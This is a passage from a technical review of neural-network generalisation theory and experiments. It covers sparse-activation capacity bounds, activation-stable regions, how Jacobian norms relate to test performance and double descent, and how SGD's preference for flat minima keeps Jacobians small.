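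*Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. A network receives a three-bit address followed by eight stored bits, and has to return the bit stored at that address. Eight hidden units are enough, one per address, with thresholds so high that each unit responds only to its own address. At most one unit is active on any input, yet deleting any of the eight makes the network wrong on some inputs, whereas deleting a dead unit changes nothing. Sparsity that varies with the input is common in practice. In large transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, an input often activates as few as 3% of the units in a hidden layer.

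### Units that reliably stay inactive

Muthukumar and Sulam allow for changing sub-networks by assuming the worst one. They choose how many units in each layer to count as inactive. The remaining units leave a sub-matrix of each weight matrix, with rows for the layer itself and columns for the layer below. The norm in their bound is the largest spectral norm of any sub-matrix of that size. If two hidden units of the four-unit network count as inactive, the worst remaining pair is units 2 and 4, whose rows (0, 4) and (0, −5) have a spectral norm of 6.40. The whole layer has the same norm, so counting two units as inactive does not reduce the norm in the bound, even though no input activates units 2 and 4 together.

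A layer of 1,000 units has too many sub-matrices to check one by one, so Muthukumar and Sulam use an upper estimate, the length of the longest row times √(1 + μ), where μ measures how much the rows overlap. For each row, they add up the absolute values of its dot products with the other rows in the sub-matrix. They then divide the largest of these sums by the squared length of the longest row to get μ. For units 2 and 4, μ is 20/25 = 0.8 and the estimate is 5 × √1.8 ≈ 6.71. If all the rows are at right angles to each other, μ is zero and the estimate is the length of the longest row, however many units are active.

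The proof adds noise to the weights, which can switch units on, so Nagarajan and Kolter's bound depended on the smallest pre-activation in the network. Muthukumar and Sulam avoid this with a radius, the largest relative change in the weights that is guaranteed to keep a chosen set of inactive units inactive. At (1, 1), units 3 and 4 have pre-activations of −1 and −5. The longest row has length 5 and the input has length √2, so changing a row by a fraction r of that length moves its pre-activation by at most 7.07r. The radius is 1/7.07 ≈ 0.14 if both units count as inactive, and 5/7.07 ≈ 0.71 if only unit 4 does. A unit with a pre-activation of −0.001 therefore need not make the bound loose, because it can count as possibly active. The active units don't have to stay active either, since the norm of the sub-matrix covers them in both states.

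For a network with K hidden layers and n training examples, the bound is, without constants and logarithms,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with too small a margin) + 2K × (share of training examples with too small a radius in some layer) + √(KL/n).

KL is the same divergence as in the earlier PAC-Bayes bounds. More noise lowers it but raises the margin and radius that each example needs. Counting more units as inactive lowers the norms and therefore the required margin, but it also shrinks the radius that each example has.

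Sparsity also lowers the divergence directly, through what Muthukumar and Sulam call the effective width. For a layer of 1,000 units on top of another layer of 1,000, with 100 possibly active units in each, the effective width is 100 × log 1,000 ≈ 691. If all the units may be active, it is 6,908. The divergence is roughly proportional to the effective width, so sparsity reduces it by about a factor of ten. The logarithm appears because it isn't known in advance which units will be active, so the noise must be harmless for every possible set of 100. Because of the logarithm, the effective width in this example is smaller than the real width only if fewer than about one unit in seven may be active.

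Muthukumar and Sulam point out that their bound is not exponential in depth, unlike those built on products of spectral norms. Products of the sub-matrix norms do affect the required margin and radius, but these enter the bound only through the shares of training examples that fail to meet them, which can't exceed 1. However, for those shares to be small, the noise added to the weights must shrink as the product grows, and √KL grows in inverse proportion to the noise. If ten layers each have a sub-matrix norm of 2 and the margins equal the input norms, the noise in each layer must stay below about 1/41,000 of the weights' size for the examples to pass the margin test. The method's gain over the 2017 PAC-Bayes bound therefore comes from using the norms of the sub-matrices instead of the full matrices, and from the smaller effective width.

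They computed the bound for networks with one hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 units, trained on up to 55,000 MNIST digits. Even the narrowest network had about 79,000 weights, more than the number of training examples. They centred the distribution fixed before training either on a network with all weights at zero or on a network trained on 5% of the data, and a penalty during training kept the weights close to that centre. The bound was non-vacuous at width 100 with the pre-trained centre, but close to 1 with the zero centre. It did not grow drastically for wider networks.

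A network trained on 2,750 digits already classifies fairly well, so the non-vacuous bound is partly due to pre-training rather than sparsity. Muthukumar and Sulam provide better evidence for sparsity by measuring how much of each network the bound depends on. For each training image, they found the largest number of units that reliably stay inactive and computed the share of the weights that connect the remaining units. That share was smaller in wider networks, which probably explains why the bound hardly worsens as width increases.

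### At most k active units on every input

The radii belong to one trained network. Awasthi and colleagues instead study the capacity of a whole class, which contains every network with one hidden layer of s ReLU units in which at most k are active on any allowed input. Each unit has a threshold tⱼ, so the network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x − tⱼ).

The class also limits |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ and |vⱼtⱼ| for each unit. Let A be the limit on |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ times the largest input length, which is the most that a unit with a threshold of zero can contribute to the output. Let T be the limit on |vⱼtⱼ|. If all s units can be active at once, the Rademacher complexity can grow like A × s/√n, as in the path-norm bound.

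Awasthi and colleagues replaced s by √(skd), where d is the number of inputs to the network. Once we know which training examples activate a unit, the unit is a linear function on those examples and easy to bound. A flat boundary separates those examples from the rest, and in d dimensions such boundaries can separate n points in only about nᵈ ways. The logarithm of that number, d log n, appears under the square root. The bound improves on the dense rate only if s is larger than kd. For MNIST images, with 784 pixels and k = 100, that means more than 78,400 hidden units. Awasthi and colleagues suspected that d was a by-product of their proof and conjectured that it could be removed.

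Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, proved this in September 2026, apart from a logarithmic factor. Their main step is a count. Make a table with one row per training example and one column per unit, and put a mark wherever the unit is active on the example. Each row has at most k marks, so the table has at most kn. If column j has nⱼ marks, unit j can match the random signs on those nⱼ examples to an extent of about A√nⱼ. Adding up the units gives

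A × Σⱼ √nⱼ ≤ A × √(s × Σⱼ nⱼ) ≤ A × √(skn),

with equality when the marks are spread evenly over the columns. Dividing by n gives A√(sk/n).

It is hard to prove that each unit matches the signs only to the extent of A√nⱼ, because the weights may depend on the signs. The usual approach replaces the possible units with a finite list of approximate ones. But a small error in the pre-activation can make an inactive unit slightly active, so errors can occur on all n examples. Li and colleagues shift each approximate pre-activation down by the size of the largest error. Every inactive unit then stays at exactly zero, and errors occur only on the nⱼ examples where the unit is active. The length of the list depends on the norms and not on d, so there is no need to count the ways of separating the examples.

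### Three rates for the same width

The table gives the capacity in multiples of A for s = 10,000 units, k = 100 and n = 50,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and thresholds. In the last row, the same 100 units are active on every input, so the other 9,900 have no effect.

| Network | Units in use | Examples per unit | Match per unit (square root) | Sum over units, divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
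| Dense | 10,000 | 50,000 | 224 | 44.7 |
| 100 active units, varying with the input | 10,000 | 500 on average | 22.4 | 4.47 |
| 100 fixed units | 100 | 50,000 | 224 | 0.447 |

Each step down the table reduces the capacity by a factor of √(s/k) = 10. The two sparse networks have the same total activity, five million pairs of an example and an active unit, and differ only in how that activity is spread across units. A unit that is active on 100 times as many examples matches the random signs only ten times as well, so spreading the same activity over 100 times as many units raises the total match by a factor of ten. Limiting the number of active units per input reduces capacity tenfold relative to a dense network, and a further tenfold reduction requires using the same units on all inputs.

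The 4.47 is a growth rate rather than a guaranteed bound, because it leaves out the logarithmic factor in Li and colleagues' upper bound. That factor is (log 2n)^(3/2), or about 39 here, and including it raises the 4.47 to 175, which is worse than the dense bound. It is still not known whether the factor can be removed.

The lower bound is firmer at this size, because an explicit construction achieves it. Divide the 10,000 units into 100 clusters of 100 identical units. Choose 100 inputs at right angles to one another and let each cluster respond to one of them. If the 50,000 examples are spread evenly over these inputs, each cluster covers 500 examples. Random signs on 500 examples typically have an imbalance of about 17.8 between plus and minus. Give each cluster an output of +100A or −100A, whichever agrees with the majority. The average match is then

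100 clusters × 100A × 17.8 / 50,000 ≈ 3.6A.

So no better proof can bring the capacity of this class anywhere near the 0.447A of 100 fixed units.

Li and colleagues also proved that, for one particular loss and with outputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, no learning rule can always come closer to the best network in the class than √(s/(kn)), up to a constant. With the numbers above, this expression is about 0.045. The k is in the denominator because the scaling divides the outputs by their largest possible value, not because more active units make learning easier.

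### Thresholds and the range of inputs

Large thresholds add little to the capacity. Since |vⱼ|wⱼ·x lies between −A and A, a unit whose scaled threshold |vⱼ|tⱼ is below −A is active on every input, and lowering the threshold further only adds a constant to the output. At most k units can be active on every input, so these constants add at most kT/√n to the capacity. For the numbers above that is 0.447T, the same as for 100 fixed units. In Awasthi and colleagues' bound, the threshold term grows with the width.

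Thresholds matter much more when they interact with the set of inputs on which the limit of k active units holds. Suppose that all thresholds are zero and that the limit holds for every input up to some length. Each unit's pre-activation at −x is the negative of its pre-activation at x, so one can choose x such that every unit with non-zero weights is active at exactly one of the two inputs. At most k units are active at each input, so at most 2k units have non-zero weights. The four-unit network, with two active units at (1, 1) and two at (−1, −1), has exactly 2k units. For at most 100 of 10,000 units to be active at every such input, at least 9,800 must have all-zero weights. Under these assumptions, the capacity is at most 4kA/√n, whatever the width.

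Positive thresholds undo this. With a scaled threshold of 0.87A, a unit is active only for long inputs within 30 degrees of its weight vector, so clusters whose directions are at least 60 degrees apart are never active together. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such directions. By Li and colleagues' estimate, 100 of them fit into 85 dimensions. The cluster construction from the lower bound therefore works again, with an output 0.13 times as large, and the capacity grows with the width as before. If the limit T on the scaled thresholds is below 0.87A, the construction still works with proportionally smaller weights, and Li and colleagues' lower bound shrinks in proportion to T but still grows with the width. The exact rate for such small thresholds remains open.

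The limit on active units must hold for every allowed input and be set before anyone sees the data. Finding that at most 3% of a transformer's units are active on the training set does not meet this condition, since new inputs could activate more. Muthukumar and Sulam's theorem does extend measurements on the training data to new inputs, but it needs the radii to do so. Li and colleagues' result also covers only one hidden layer.

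### Counting regions instead of units

Another way to use activation patterns is to count the different ones that the training data produce. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (June 2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, connect this number to the generalisation gap through the parameter Jacobian. They study regression, where the network predicts a number and the loss is half the squared error. A ridge penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, keeps the weights small.

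Their argument rests on stability. If replacing one training response with a fresh draw barely changes the fitted network's predictions, the network has not memorised the noise in that response, and the gap is small. The amount of change depends on how many directions in weight space the training data can pull on. For a network with a single output, the parameter Jacobian at training input i is a row gᵢ with one entry per weight. Average the products gᵢᵀgᵢ over the training inputs to get a matrix G. Each eigenvalue μ of G measures how strongly the predictions respond to weight changes along one direction, and in the simplest case that direction contributes

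(μ/(μ + λ))²

to the *effective dimension*. With λ = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.98 and an eigenvalue of 0.001 contributes 0.008. In general, the curvature of the training loss takes the place of μ + λ. If the noise in the responses is Gaussian with variance v and the effective dimension is D,

expected gap ≤ √(8 × v × (training loss) × D/n) + 2vD/n,

where the training loss and D are averages over the noise.

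In one experiment, the network had 512 hidden units, 51,712 weights and 4,096 training examples. Its effective dimension was about 12.6 at the start of training and 3.5 at the end. On artificial data and two real datasets, on house prices and wine quality, the bound stayed above the observed gaps but close to them. Such close agreement is unusual for a theoretical bound, but it is easier to achieve in this setting. Kharel and colleagues keep the inputs fixed, so the gap covers only new responses at the same inputs. The proof also assumes the squared loss and a solution that changes smoothly with the responses.

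G has few large eigenvalues when the rows gᵢ fall into a few tight groups, and activation patterns affect this grouping. For one hidden layer, the entry of gᵢ for an output weight vⱼ is the output of unit j. The entries for the unit's incoming weights are vⱼxᵢ if the unit is active and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches, these entries change gradually with the input, so nearby inputs have similar rows. When a unit switches, the entries for its incoming weights jump between zero and vⱼxᵢ. Kharel and colleagues therefore split the input space into *activation-stable regions*, connected sets of inputs with the same activation pattern, and count only the regions that contain data.

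Within a region, the rate at which gᵢ changes with the input is

√( (spectral norm of the active rows)² + (sum of the squared output weights of the active units) ),

apart from a factor that depends on the width. In the four-unit network, it is √(16 + 2) ≈ 4.2 at (1, 1) and √(25 + 5) ≈ 5.5 at (−1, −1), although two units are active at both. Switching a unit off can lower this rate but never raise it. If the data lie on a four-dimensional surface and the rate L is about the same in all M occupied regions, the limit on the effective dimension grows like M^(1/3) × L^(4/3). Eight times as many regions double it, and so does a rate that is about 1.7 times as large.

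Nobody has a general formula for M in trained networks, so Kharel and colleagues measured it. They report that the data occupied orders of magnitude fewer regions than the network had weights. This alone is weak evidence that the network is simple, because 2,048 training inputs can occupy at most 2,048 regions, and the network had 51,712 weights. Comparing the number of occupied regions with the number of examples is more informative.

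### Active units without a limit on the weights

Every rate in the table of three networks is a multiple of A. Multiplying all the incoming weights and thresholds by ten makes A and the capacity ten times as large, but leaves every activation pattern, and therefore the number of active units, unchanged.

The scale of a classifier's outputs doesn't affect its predicted labels, but in one case a limit on the number of active units restricts which labellings a network can produce. If the units have no thresholds and at most k are active in every input direction, at most 2k units are useful, whatever the size of the weights. The VC dimension is then finite and independent of the original width, but it is still large. With k = 100 and 784 inputs, 200 units have 157,000 weights, about three times the number of MNIST training images.

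If units have thresholds, a network can fit random labels perfectly even when at most one unit is active on each input. Awasthi and colleagues show that 1,024 units, at most one of them active at a time, can compute any function of ten binary variables. The same idea works for any training set of distinct inputs of length 1. Each example gets its own unit, with a weight vector that points in the direction of the example and a threshold high enough that no other example activates the unit. The sign of the output weight matches the label.

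A network in which each unit responds to only one example needs as many units as examples and, if some examples are close together, very large weights. Suppose that two inputs of length 1 lie 0.1 apart. If their units are never to be active together, each unit must switch off halfway to the other example. If a unit's weight vector points towards its own example, the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the input has fallen only from 1 to 0.99875 by the halfway point. With an output weight of 1, the unit then needs an incoming weight vector of length 800 to produce an output of 1 at its own example. A limit on the norms therefore rules out this network, even though it satisfies a limit on the number of active units.

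## Do networks with smaller Jacobians generalise better in experiments?

In most experiments on image classifiers, networks with smaller Jacobians generalise better, provided the networks fit their training data about equally well. The evidence is correlational, though, and most of the measured norms depend on the size of a network's outputs as well as its sensitivity.

### Thousands of fully connected networks

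In 2018, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Widths ranged from 1 to 65,536 units and depths from 2 to 65 layers, and the settings included five activation functions and five optimisers. To prevent differences in how well the networks fit the training data from affecting the comparison, they used only networks with 100% training accuracy, or at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100, which left about 2,100 for each dataset.

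For each network they computed the Jacobian of the class probabilities, which are the softmax of the raw scores, and averaged its Frobenius norm over the test images. Networks with a smaller average norm had smaller generalisation gaps. A smaller experiment, with up to 3,000 units per layer and 20 layers, gave the same result on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Random labels raised both the generalisation gap and the Jacobian norm. So did leaving out randomly shifted and mirrored training images, replacing the ReLU with a HardSigmoid, and using an optimiser that processes the whole training set at every step. The HardSigmoid result is unexpected, because a HardSigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1, while a ReLU's has no upper limit. The optimiser comparison is less clean than most, because the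 full-batch optimiser, L-BFGS, also computes its steps differently. So is the comparison with shifted and mirrored images, because few networks reached 100% training accuracy on them and it includes some that didn't. The networks trained on these images did have higher test accuracy, though, so their smaller gap doesn't come only from a worse fit.

Their other measure was the number of units that switch on or off along a path of shifted copies of a test image. It tracked the generalisation gap in the paired comparisons, except the one between optimisers. It generally did not track the gap across networks of different sizes, because a larger network has more units that can switch.

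For single test images, the Jacobian norm is a less dependable guide. With two classes and a probability p for the correct one, the norm is

√2 × p(1 − p) × (length of the gradient of the score difference).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong. Novak and colleagues derived similar formulas for more classes and compared them with measurements on 1,000 test images. Images with the largest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

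### Before or after the softmax

The same formula shows that the norm depends on the scale of the outputs. Doubling every score doubles the Jacobian of the scores without changing any predicted label. If the two scores differ by 5 at some image, the doubling also divides the Jacobian of the probabilities there by about 73, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.0066 to 0.000045.

Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the scores predicted test performance less well than that of the probabilities. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran later found the opposite in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*. They added Gaussian noise to test images and measured the variance of the resulting change in the outputs. For weak noise, this variance is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, and it is more than ten times faster to compute. The table gives the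 correlations with test loss for four convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | Before the softmax | After the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance under input noise | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The two studies relate the Jacobian to different quantities, which may explain why they disagree. Novak and colleagues compared it with the gap in accuracy, which does not change when all scores double. Forouzesh and colleagues compared it with the cross-entropy loss on test data, which grows with the scores when a network makes confident mistakes. They point out that dividing the scores by α divides the loss by about α and the output variance by about α². Networks that differed only in the scale of their scores would therefore lie on a straight line in a plot of log loss against log variance.

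This weakens their most striking result, a correlation of 0.97 between the two logarithms across several convolutional architectures. Some of the networks started from weights with variance 1, far above the usual value. At a width of 500, such weights multiply the squared size of a signal by about 250 in every layer. The log of the test loss reaches about 20 in their plots, whereas guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Much of the 0.97 correlation probably reflects output scale, so the 0.65 in the table, from networks with test accuracies of up to 87%, is a better guide to the strength of the link.

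Other comparisons in the study agree with Novak and colleagues. Dropout, max-pooling and especially batch normalisation lowered both the sensitivity and the test loss. A convolutional network had a much lower sensitivity and a lower test loss than a fully connected network with the same number of weights (450,000).

Forouzesh and colleagues also offer a reason for the link. A model's expected squared error splits into a bias, which is small if the model fits its training data and has enough of it, and a variance, which measures how much its predictions differ between training runs. Under strong assumptions about the weights and inputs, they show that this variance is proportional to the output variance under input noise. The argument leaves out label errors, which the sensitivity cannot reflect because it is calculated without labels.

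### Geometric complexity

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define the *geometric complexity* of a network as the average of the squared Frobenius norm of its Jacobian over the training data:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖_F².

Geometric complexity is the average, over the training examples, of the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the scores. In a ReLU network this Jacobian is constant within each linear region, so each region counts in proportion to the number of training examples in it. If half the training data of the four-unit network lay in the region containing (1, 1) and half in the region containing (1, −1), its geometric complexity would be (25 + 34)/2 = 29.5.

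Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and batch sizes. Every network reached zero training loss. Higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy.

Measuring a network on its training data could make it look smoother than it is. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) notes that *geometric complexity* on a dataset is an unbiased estimate of its average over all possible inputs, but this holds only if the dataset is sampled independently of the network, and the training data is not. The difference may be small in practice, since Forouzesh and colleagues found almost the same sensitivity on training and test images for the few architectures they checked.

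### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. The peak lies near the *interpolation threshold*, the smallest size at which the model fits its training data perfectly. The parameter count keeps increasing, so it cannot explain the second fall. When Dherin and colleagues widened ResNet18 networks, geometric complexity followed the same curve as the test loss. Plotted against geometric complexity instead of width, the test loss formed a single, rather noisy U shape.

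Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in some cases with 20% of the training labels randomised. They used neither weight decay nor batch normalisation. They measured the root mean square of the Jacobian's spectral norm over the training images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with label noise, this measure and the test error both peaked at the interpolation threshold, which was at a width setting of 14 for the convolutional networks and 5 for the ResNets, out of a maximum of 64. The product of the layers' spectral norms also peaked near the threshold.

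Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded the Lipschitz constant from below by the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any training example, and from above by the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Both bounds followed double descent in convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the gap between the bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude, and the upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training.

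The part of the curve beyond the threshold is the most informative because all the networks there fit the training data. In that range, wider networks have smaller Jacobians and lower test error. But width changes many things at once. Gamba and colleagues found that most layers of the wider networks ended up closer to their starting weights, so these experiments cannot show which change improves generalisation.

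During training, the relationship is reversed. An untrained network has a small Jacobian and performs no better than guessing. In Khromov and Singh's fully connected networks, the lower value grew during training by a factor of 63 at a width of 256 and by a factor of 40 at a width of 65,536. Gamba and colleagues found that the Jacobian norm nearly levelled off in wide networks once they fitted the data, but kept growing in networks near the threshold.

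### Equal fit

A network that gives the same output for every input has a Jacobian of zero but has learned nothing. A small Jacobian is therefore a sign of good generalisation only among networks that fit the training data about equally well.

Novak and colleagues found larger Jacobians with random labels, but Dherin and colleagues found that the geometric complexity of a ResNet18 fell as they randomised more of the labels. Khromov and Singh's experiments suggest how both can be right. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random, whatever the input. A network too small to memorise them minimises its squared error by predicting 0 everywhere, which gives a Jacobian of zero. A larger network can fit every label, but only if its output changes steeply between neighbouring examples. As Khromov and Singh shuffled more of the CIFAR-10 labels, from 0% to 100%, the Jacobian norm rose and then fell,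 and it peaked at a higher noise level for larger networks. Novak and colleagues kept only networks that had fitted all their random labels, so their comparison falls in the range where the norm rises with noise.

Networks with equal accuracy can differ in the scale of their outputs. Among networks with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, Novak and colleagues found training losses that differed by many orders of magnitude, and the network that generalised best had one of the higher losses. When a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its output scores lowers its loss, so the sizes of the scores must have varied widely too.

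### Dividing by the margin

Taking the ratio of the Jacobian norm to the margin removes the effect of scale, as it does for weight norms. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) tested such a ratio, dividing a network's average margin by an estimate of its Lipschitz constant. By the same argument as in Sokolić and colleagues' bound, this ratio limits how close an input can be to one with a different predicted label. Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, all to at least 99% training accuracy.

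For the eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the ratio rose with width and followed the same trend as test accuracy, whereas standard weight norms did not. The average distance to the nearest input with a different label, estimated by searching for small input changes that alter the prediction, also rose. Among these studies, this one controls most cleanly for both fit and scale, but it varies little besides width and depth, and test accuracy was only about 50%.

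von Berg and colleagues also prove a result that fits the second fall in double descent. It assumes noisy labels and inputs on which smooth functions stay close to their average. If a class of classifiers with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d inputs better than the best possible error rate, the average distance to the decision boundary is at most proportional to √(p/(nd)), as long as that term dominates. Networks with p close to n must then have boundaries very near the data. Keeping them far away takes about nd parameters, or 154 million for CIFAR-10. The number could be much lower if images vary in fewer than 3,072 independent ways. More parameters only make a smoother fit possible, and the theorem does not show that training finds one.

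*Neural Expansion* (2026) applies the idea to single directions. It measures how far one can move from a training image in a given direction before the label changes. To a first approximation, this distance is at least the margin divided by the rate at which the scores change in that direction. The network's sensitivity varies greatly between directions. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input directions, typically only 10 to 15 singular values of the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer were significantly above zero. For a network trained on MNIST, the average distance grew from about 7 after one pass through the data to 11.5 after 50, but it shrank along the most sensitive directions, which a single norm would not show.

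The same paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between these distances and test accuracy over ten passes through the data. That is weak evidence about generalisation, since almost anything that grows steadily during training will correlate with accuracy.

The table compares how the studies handled the two confounds.

| Study | Equal training fit | Output scale removed |
|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues | Yes, except with shifted images | No |
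| Forouzesh and colleagues | Roughly, with training losses near zero | No |
| Dherin and colleagues | For learning rates and batch sizes | No |
| Gamba and colleagues | Only beyond the interpolation threshold | No |
| Khromov and Singh | Only beyond the interpolation threshold | No |
| von Berg and colleagues | Yes, at least 99% accuracy | Yes |
| *Neural Expansion* | No, for the correlation over training | Yes |

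None of them combines a wide range of settings, as in the 2018 experiment, with a correction for scale.

### Other tasks

Most of this evidence comes from images, where a small change to the pixels rarely changes the right answer. Novak and colleagues warn that the link may not carry over to tasks such as weather forecasting, where small differences in the input can matter a great deal. Forouzesh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between log sensitivity and log test loss for networks that predict house prices, and Gamba and colleagues report a similar double descent pattern in machine translation. There is much less evidence for large language models. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian in Llama 3 on a set of language-understanding tasks. The paper's training method, WILDA,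 gave notably smaller norms than putting examples in the prompt, but comparing a few methods on one model can't establish a general relationship.

### Away from the data

A Jacobian that is small on the data can be large elsewhere, as the example of the dead unit showed. Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm of MNIST networks along closed curves through three training digits. The norm dropped sharply near each digit and was higher in between. Along random curves far from any data, it stayed roughly uniform.

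Khromov and Singh looked for larger Jacobian norms between training examples. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images at which a ResNet18 had the highest norms and blended them into a million new images. The norms rose, but by less than a factor of two. In a two-dimensional example where they could sample the whole input space densely, the largest Jacobian norm was 144, compared with 136 on the training points and 389 for the product of the layers' norms. Gamba and colleagues found that the Jacobian norm followed double descent even on random noise. These results suggest that Jacobian norms on the training data are fairly representative of typical sensitivity, but sampling cannot rule out rare inputs with much larger Jacobians.

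Average and worst-case sensitivity can differ greatly in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their size across a batch of examples. Forouzesh and colleagues found that batch normalisation greatly lowered average sensitivity. But Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of a network with batch normalisation can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1. Their proof uses two nearly identical batches. The examples in one have no component along some direction, and those in the other have a tiny one. Each normalisation layer can enlarge this component, so after enough layers the two outputs are far apart.

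The proof uses specially chosen weights, so it does not show that trained networks behave this way. But Soleymani and colleagues tested a related prediction on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that noise that added new directions to an image's pixel matrix reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise confined to the directions already present.

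## What keeps Jacobians small during training, and does penalising them help?

Ordinary training does not explicitly limit the input-output Jacobian, but higher learning rates and smaller batches lower geometric complexity, the average squared Jacobian norm on the training data. The usual explanation involves flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the training loss. Flat minima tend to generalise better, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of examples, tends to end up in them when the learning rate is high and the batches are small.

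### From flat minima to small Jacobians

Take a network with one output and the squared-error loss

(1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Its second derivative with respect to a single weight w is

(1/n) Σᵢ [ (∂f/∂w)² + (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) × ∂²f/∂w² ].

If the network fits every training example exactly, the second term is zero. Adding up the first term over all weights gives the trace of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, a common measure of how sharply the loss curves:

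trace = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ)‖²,

where g(xᵢ) is the parameter Jacobian at xᵢ. At zero training error, then, a flat minimum is one with a small parameter Jacobian on the training data.

The link to the input-output Jacobian comes from the first layer, because the input enters the network only through the product W₁x. Let s be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the first layer's pre-activations. The derivative with respect to W₁ has norm ‖s‖ × ‖x‖, and the derivative with respect to the input has norm at most ‖s‖ × ‖W₁‖. Eliminating ‖s‖ gives

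‖J(x)‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × (norm of the first layer's part of g(x)).

The first layer's part is never larger than the whole of g(x), so squaring and averaging over the training data gives

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖xᵢ‖²) × trace.

Ma and Ying (2021) proved this inequality in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. In the four-unit network at (1, 1), the first layer's part of the parameter Jacobian has norm 2, so the norm of the input Jacobian is at most (6.40/1.41) × 2 ≈ 9.1, and its true value is 5. Using the whole parameter Jacobian, whose norm is √29, raises the bound to 24.4, which is looser than the product of the spectral norms (16.9).

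Dherin and colleagues tightened the inequality by using every layer. A small change in the input changes what each later layer receives, and a suitable change in that layer's weights would have the same effect on the output. Every layer therefore supplies its own inequality. For one output and no biases, adding them up gives

‖J(x)‖² ≤ ‖g(x)‖² / (T₁² + … + T_L²),

where Tᵢ is the length of layer i's input, divided by the spectral norm of Wᵢ and by the spectral norm of the Jacobian from the network's input to that layer's input. In the example, T₁² is 0.05 and T₂² is 0.22, and the limit falls from 24.4 to 10.3. But weight norms now appear in every layer's term. A smaller parameter Jacobian leads to a smaller input-output Jacobian only if the sum of the Tᵢ² does not shrink just as fast.

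The first-layer inequality has a similar weakness, because ‖W₁‖ could be large. In a ReLU network, scaling up the first layer and scaling down the second by the same factor doesn't change any output. Ma and Ying reply that gradient descent keeps the sizes of neighbouring layers in balance. In a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the norm of W₁ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over 20,000 steps and was only 2.27 at step 50,000.

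The choice of squared error as the loss matters too. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero. With two classes, its curvature contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. Doubling the scores of an example with a margin of 5 divides this factor by about 146, while the squared parameter Jacobian grows at most fourfold. The loss therefore becomes much flatter even though the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the input doubles.

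### Why SGD ends up in flat minima

Near a minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in each weight. If its curvature is h and the learning rate is η, a gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. When h exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, and training cannot converge there.

Ma and Ying extended this argument to random batches of size B. They call a minimum stable of order k if the k-th moments of the distance from it stay bounded. At such a minimum, the derivatives gᵢⱼ of the output at example i with respect to weight j satisfy

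(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢⱼ^(2k) ≤ 2ᵏ B^(k−1) / ηᵏ.

For k = 1 this is again the 2/η limit, which does not depend on the batch size. For k = 2 the average fourth power is at most 4B/η², so reducing the batch size from 100 to 10 makes the limit ten times stricter. Small batches thus rule out minima at which a few examples have very large gradients. However, these limits apply to single weights, so with a million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, the first limit still allows a trace of 20 million.

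The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. Ma and Ying plotted the typical size of the parameter Jacobian against that of the input-output Jacobian for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10. The two were strongly correlated, and both were small after training with high learning rates or small batches.

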